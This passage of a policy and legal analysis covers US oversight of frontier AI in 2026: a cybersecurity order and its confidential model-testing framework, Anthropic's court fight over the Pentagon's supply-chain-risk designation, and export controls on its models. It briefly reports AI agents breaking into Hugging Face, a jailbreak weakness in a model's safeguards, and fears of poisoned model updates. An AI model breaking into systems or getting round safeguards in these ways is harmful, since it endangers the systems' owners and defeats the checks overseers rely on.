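Under Section 3(c), Section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) treats this as support for the administration's stated commitment to a voluntary approach. But the clause limits only what Section 3 authorizes, so officials can still use their powers under other laws. That same month, they used export controls against Anthropic's models.

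Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for computer crime. Under Section 5, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. A developer that faced a demand for clearance therefore could not sue under Section 3(c) and would have to rely on another law.

Taken literally, then, the order asks a great deal of developers, but all of it is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service says this could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems a target. That risk seems greater if developers give the NSA models without safeguards, as they often do for CAISI.

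The order also gives the NSA director a lot of discretion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on money from the developers, and several already work with the agencies involved. An outside assessor could correct a poor measurement of a model's hacking ability, but published criteria would do more to limit political favouritism in choosing partners.

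The NSA also has its own interest in the models it examines. It has reportedly used Mythos on Chinese networks, so early access to a strong hacking model could help its own operations as well as American defenders. Section 3(b)(ii) calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but leaves them to the framework.

CAISI has only a small role under the order, which doesn't name it. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, among others, and the department acts through NIST's director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes Wall Street Journal reporting that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The same reporting suggested that CAISI would continue its evaluations but might no longer be able to share the findings publicly.

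### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official told Axios the administration was not obliged to "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

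The next day officials went over the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies that weren't invited didn't learn the contents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". His objection is strongest for the parts with no obvious need for secrecy, such as the procedure for submitting a model. Publishing the test questions, however, could help a developer or an attacker prepare for them.

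The fullest account of the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several people who knew about the meetings. The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version.

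Requesting a nearly finished model has advantages for both sides. Tests of an early version may reveal little about the final product, and developers would rather not show officials every experiment. But by the time a model is nearly finished, the company has probably planned its launch, so any problem that officials find will cost more to fix. The review also doesn't cover the developer's internal use of the model before submission.

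The tests mainly assess hacking ability. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* describes them as checking whether a model can find and exploit software flaws or combine several steps into a break-in. The danger became much less hypothetical in July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. When the White House announced the framework, it had not settled the metrics, the start date or how to disclose the results. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that customers won't know what a passing result means or be able to compare one tested model with another.

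The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Axios, it also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarizes a separate press report in which three people familiar with the discussions also described a review limited to closed models.

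This exemption would be hard to explain if preventing attacks were the only aim. There is more reason to test an open model before release, because nobody can recall it once people have copied it, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model or block a customer who misuses it. The exemption makes more sense if officials thought the best closed models were well ahead of open ones and did not want to burden American open models that compete with Chinese ones.

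Lobbying may also have played a part. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Lutnick and Trump in Washington the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Nvidia staff attended the August meetings. That doesn't establish that he obtained the exemption, but a company can influence a testing scheme without submitting a model to it.

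### Testing in America before Britain

The framework also left unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The question became practical in September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

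*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". The two reasons imply different policies. If the worry is unpatched American systems, the British should get a model as soon as American defenders have had time to prepare. The US government could insist on reviewing even a model that posed little danger first if the reason is nationality.

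The request was a change from 2024, when the US institute planned to work closely with the British one on its feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also went beyond the wording of the American agreements, at least as NIST has described them. Britain tests models under its own memoranda with developers, which the US government did not sign, so the White House had to rely on the companies' cooperation. Neither company immediately commented, so it is unclear whether they withheld anything.

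On 11 October, less than three weeks after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The quick reversal suggests that officials did not regard British testing as a serious danger, though they may have completed whatever security work they had in mind. Either way, developers had learned that the White House might have views about which allies could see their models and when.

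### The testing centre's independence

The testing centre had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October The Information reported that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

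According to the same report, the change began about six months earlier, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, White House officials may already have been involved in running it when it signed the May agreements. Their offices also asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of a new model, GPT-5.6. The officials who sought that restriction would therefore have authority over some of the people who evaluate models.

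ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials told the AP that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement. An informal arrangement leaves no public document to show whether the White House only receives test results or can change them.

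The centre was in a weak position to resist. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

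Critics told the Associated Press that politics might now affect the centre's decisions, or that it might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, since officials may well give a testing centre more funding when its work helps them make decisions.

The loss of formal independence probably matters less than it sounds, because the centre was always part of a department whose head the President can dismiss at will. The end of publication seems more serious, because outsiders could compare at least some of the published findings with what the government then did. If officials now restrict a model that the centre found safe, or approve one that it found dangerous, outsiders may never find out.

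### A safety check or a gate on release

These terms can be read in two main ways. The government may be checking dangerous models so that it can warn developers and help defenders prepare, or it may be setting up a requirement companies must meet before they can release a model.

The first account is the administration's own, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which lists the order's purposes as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. The texts mostly support this account. Officials get access for a limited time, the tests focus on a specific danger, and no public clause lets officials reject a model. The administration also shortened the review period when companies complained, which would be surprising if its aim were delay.

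The evidence that companies need government approval to release a model comes mainly from events rather than from the written terms. In June, before the framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed to limit access and released the model on 9 July after working closely with the government.

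A few days later CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says this position did not match what was happening, because companies' partner lists would now need explicit government approval.

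The official's statement could be literally true, since the government might approve a list of early users without approving the later public release. But for a model that finds software flaws, choosing the early users is a large part of the release decision, because a company on the list can repair its systems before its competitors have seen the model. A developer that can't proceed without an approved list also needs, in effect, the government's permission.

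These measures were short, which is some evidence against the more sinister version of the gate reading, in which officials want to hold back private AI in general. OpenAI's model was released about two weeks after the request to the company was reported, and the objection to British testing ended within a similar period. Officials with that aim would be unlikely to relent so soon. The better conclusion is that the testing agreements are a safety check, and that the administration has separately used informal requests and its other legal powers as an occasional gate. In the terms used earlier, the agreements give the government access, while the requests give it influence that can come close to control.

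Critics disagree about what should replace this mixture. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the order but wanted Congress to make its protections mandatory, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Supporters of the voluntary scheme reply that early access now is better than a mandatory system that arrives years late, according to The Next Web. Others argue that any unpredictable restriction could lead businesses and governments to adopt Chinese or other foreign models that seem easier to get, Campus Technology reports.

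That last concern counts at least as much against informal requests as against a statute. A law could set a public threshold, a deadline for the government's answer and a right of appeal. It would give officials more formal power, but developers might find it easier to predict and challenge than a phone call from the White House.

The timing of the agreements may also reflect pressure that no published text would show. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached theirs about two months after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in the same month that the government took Anthropic's newest models off the market. The companies could have inferred that resisting the government was risky without any official threatening them. However, OpenAI publicly urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests it did not see the centre's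 tests as an imposition. It may have preferred regular examination by technical staff to sudden requests from the White House.

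## Military contracts and the Anthropic court case

Military contracts provide better evidence than the testing agreements of what officials would do if a developer refused, because no developer has openly refused a testing agreement. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms of use, the government stopped doing business with the company, and the lawsuits that followed made emails, memos and sworn statements public.

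The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin decided the case without a trial, on facts she treated as undisputed. A fact counts as undisputed if the other side offered no evidence against it, so some of these facts rest on the word of Anthropic's staff.

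### The 2025 agreements

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each capped at $200 million. Anthropic's and OpenAI's were prototype "other transaction" agreements, which free the Pentagon from many of the usual procurement rules. The office wanted the companies to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for a range of military work. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered integrating AI across the Pentagon.

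The department already knew Anthropic well, according to the district court. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Officials gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

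Anthropic could not technically enforce these two prohibitions or see how the department used Claude. The prohibitions still mattered, because officials who take contracts seriously would avoid a prohibited use even if Anthropic could never find out.

Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" terms applied to all four companies, and Anthropic's rivals had reportedly accepted the terms for unclassified work by late February. OpenAI announced a further Pentagon deal on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "safety theater" in a staff message that later leaked. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and added that OpenAI itself had later described its deal as confusing.

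If OpenAI's safety layer does restrict what the model will do, the department accepted a technical limit from one company while refusing a contractual limit from another. That would suggest officials objected more to a supplier's right to impose limits than to the limits themselves. There is too little evidence about the layer to support a firmer conclusion.

### The dispute in early 2026

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gives two reasons: current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and mass domestic surveillance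 violates Americans' fundamental rights.

In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared. The department considered the law a sufficient limit, so the two sides could agree that the military should obey the law and still disagree about the clause.

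Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording from December until early March, and Lin found their emails respectful throughout. Public statements were sharper. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel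 Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the government's own deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

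Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

### What the supply-chain laws permit

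Congress passed the law now known as 10 USC 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the purchase of sensitive national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. The exclusion can also cover technology that another contractor buys for such a system. The secretary must identify a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it.

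Before excluding anyone, the secretary must consult procurement officials and state in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell the relevant congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

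Suppliers have few rights under this law. The secretary can skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor and can sometimes withhold his reasons. If he does, another clause restricts court review. An analysis in Lawfare, an online law journal, found several ways Anthropic could get around that clause. In this case, the government put its whole administrative record on the public docket.

Hegseth also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 USC 4713). It works similarly but defines a supply-chain risk to cover sabotage or manipulation by "any person" rather than by an adversary. There are two cases because Anthropic had to challenge that designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

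### The effect on other contractors

Hegseth's announcement went well beyond either law. Taken literally, it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* noted that he seemed to regard the decision as final, although there was no sign yet that the department had put it into effect. Anthropic told its customers that a designation could affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

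The government's lawyers later took much the same position. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they gave assurances that military contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for work with other agencies. They also said the designation under section 3252 would not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, though the department might forbid that in some other way.

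Agencies and companies had reacted before these assurances came. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among the agencies that stopped using Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

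Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. A company asking for an injunction has an incentive to estimate high, but even a small fraction of that loss could exceed the Pentagon agreement's maximum value of $200 million. The government replied that Anthropic had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary order was protecting the company by then.

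### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic went to both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the situation as it was before 27 February but still allowed the department to stop using Claude by lawful means. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

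On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The ruling left that designation in force while an injunction blocked the other one.

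Lin's final ruling in August rested on several grounds. One was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Nobody in the department had described the company as a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. The government therefore had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly, and Lin held that it had not proved this.

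The court also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. It found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit section 3252, because openly refusing a contract term is very different from secret sabotage. The department had also broken its own procedure. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The notices to Congress did not discuss alternatives.

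The department's reasons also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access a model once the department has installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin saw this change, and the fact that the memo was prepared within one business day of Hegseth's announcement, as signs that officials had written the justification to fit a decision they had already made.

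Anthropic lost on some claims. Lin rejected its argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to think that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the Act. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Judging by the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the apparent answer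 to the retaliation claim is that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Was there a supply-chain risk? | No, because the law concerns covert acts by an adversary | Yes, the department had sufficient grounds |
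| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Could it act without notice? | No, because it showed no urgency | Yes, on urgent national security grounds |

Different statutes can explain the disagreement about supply-chain risk, but not the one about speech, since the Constitution and most of the facts were the same in both cases. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit had already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, as passages in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) show. Lin, however, thought the refusal alone would not have led to such measures.

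Neither court decided whether a supplier should set limits on lawful military use, or whether Anthropic was right about how reliable its models were. The courts also did not rule on whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed the government to compel Anthropic, because Hegseth never used it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress had described the threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive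 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a slim basis for a forecast, but the split panel and a conflicting ruling in California also improve Anthropic's chances.

The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the request by 20 November. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit made its decision. At the start of December, the department could exclude Anthropic under the 2018 Act, but could not use section 3252 or the wider bans that Lin had found unlawful.

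### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The government's argument starts from the principle, which Anthropic accepts, that public officials make military decisions. Those officials are subject to the law and answer to Congress, the courts and voters, while a supplier answers to none of them for its views on warfare. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the armed forces' lawful options would depend on whose software they had bought.

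Officials also worried that a commander might not have time to ask Anthropic for an exception to one of the two limits. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for such an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, although the existing contract clearly permitted that use.

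The department added that nobody can fully inspect an AI model, so it has to trust whoever trains the next version, and that it is harder to trust a supplier that disapproves of some lawful missions. This argument seems to have impressed two of the three appeal judges. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". The government also argued that ending the department's own contracts would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach the department's systems through other contractors.

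On speech, the government pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the department kept negotiating after the company's public statements. It also argued that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had underrated the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

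Anthropic replied that it wanted no part in operational decisions. Its two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use, and as far as it knew they had never affected a mission. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and after the designation he promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost for as long as the move took. On the technical risk, the company said the department and its cloud providers test every new model, and the department decides whether to install it.

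The government's principle is a good reason to buy from someone else. An army can reasonably decline to depend on a supplier whose terms exclude some lawful missions, and Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by telephone probably made matters worse, because it sounded more like a veto than a fixed rule would have. But the principle is a much weaker reason to call the supplier a potential saboteur. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model that officials can't fully inspect, which left distrust of the company as its only argument. Anthropic's technical answer is not conclusive, because testing could miss a well-hidden flaw, but the government offered Lin no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate.

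### A customer changing supplier or a state seeking control

Several facts are consistent with the department acting as a dissatisfied customer. It spent months negotiating over a single clause, had other suppliers available, and wanted six more months of service so that it could switch smoothly. It did not ask Anthropic for shares, a board seat or a say in when the company released its models. The government's lawyers also told the court that the designation excluded Anthropic only from purchases for national security systems.

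But most of the measures the government announced went beyond what a customer would need. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, in its review of the May hearing, contrasts what the department did with simply winding down the relationship. The President's ban covered agencies with no role in defence. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic. Penalties this broad are more consistent with a government seeking control than with one acting as a customer.

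Lin, like Rozenshtein, thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation. The two make sense together if officials wanted to stop depending on Anthropic's permission, but not if they feared sabotage.

They may also simply have been angry. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic", and an official can want to punish a critic without holding a view on who should control AI. The government's later dealings with the company suggest that the anger was not shared across the government. In April, while the department was defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

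The best reading is that the Pentagon's demand was one a customer might make, but the government's response was an attempt to gain control over military use. The dispute is poor evidence that the government wanted to direct Anthropic's research or civilian products.

The September ruling may also change how other contractors behave. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that the ruling's broad interpretation of the 2018 Act may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The government admitted that it had no power to order such a boycott, but it would achieve part of the same effect if many contractors stopped as a precaution.

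## The export-control order on Anthropic's models

Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict who could access the company's newest models. The order affected customers around the world who had no dealings with the US government.

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

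At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to Bloomberg, which saw a copy, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model (News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave it 90 minutes to do so.

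### Why Anthropic disabled the models for everyone

Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Any foreign user it failed to spot could have put it in breach, so the company disabled both models for every customer the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as having reached hundreds of millions of people.

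The order also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking access from abroad. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco therefore needed a licence just as a customer in Toronto did, and so did Anthropic's own foreign staff. A company that makes controlled hardware can comply by checking the citizenship of the few employees who handle the designs, but a developer that sells to the public would have to check all its customers as well.

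Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers and their customers to consider whether they need similar checks.

The shutdown also affected America's allies. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

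Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. A rule about nationality was an odd response, because an American criminal could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to Americans with the weakness still there. The order took the product off the market only because the company had no other way to comply. Lutnick may not have intended this outcome, but the short deadline made it likely.

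### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on one provision about emerging technology and another about foreign military intelligence.

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned Lutnick's use of it in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wrote that another part of the section requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. They asked whether Lutnick had met these requirements and, if not, what allowed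 him to skip them. Lutnick had sent his own letter only three days after the models came out, which left little time for public notice.

Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in a country of concern, such as China or Russia. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared its models would reach such users, according to a Reuters story published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

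Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives this fear a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. The department could reply that intelligence services use front companies and false identities, so a list of countries would not stop them. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers but less convincing for British government testers or Anthropic's own employees, whose identities the company knew.

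The department has normally used is-informed letters more narrowly. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it has fairly regularly sent them to American companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China, requiring licences for deals with specific parties. The letters are private, and public restrictions often follow. Just Security therefore considers this order unprecedented in its breadth, though the method is familiar.

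### Models and remote access as exports

The order departed from earlier practice by treating the model itself as a controlled item. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights, which a thief or a buyer could copy and take abroad. Under the 2018 Act, "technology" means information, such as missile blueprints, that is necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not say what item Fable 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations do include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996 and can't have referred to systems like Claude.

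The order also treated remote use as an export. When a customer abroad sends Claude a question, the model stays on its servers and only the answer is sent to the customer. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

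On 30 June, Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects a judgment that the bureau lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law only to settle doubt about whether it already exists. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they show how the bureau itself understood the law. Even so, a court might let the bureau change its interpretation for a product that can write attack code, and Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible.

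Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order worried developers and their customers, and its legal reasoning could apply far beyond Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a company could need a licence whenever foreigners use its AI service or foreign employees maintain its systems. Controls on models could also widen CFIUS's powers over a developer's foreign investors. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned only with these models' offensive abilities. It suggests that the bureau could publish technical thresholds under a temporary export category, so that developers would know which capabilities worry the government.

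### The official account and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick named a danger in his letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Within two days, a senior administration official gave a rather different reason. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported the official's view that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) summarises the administration's account that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

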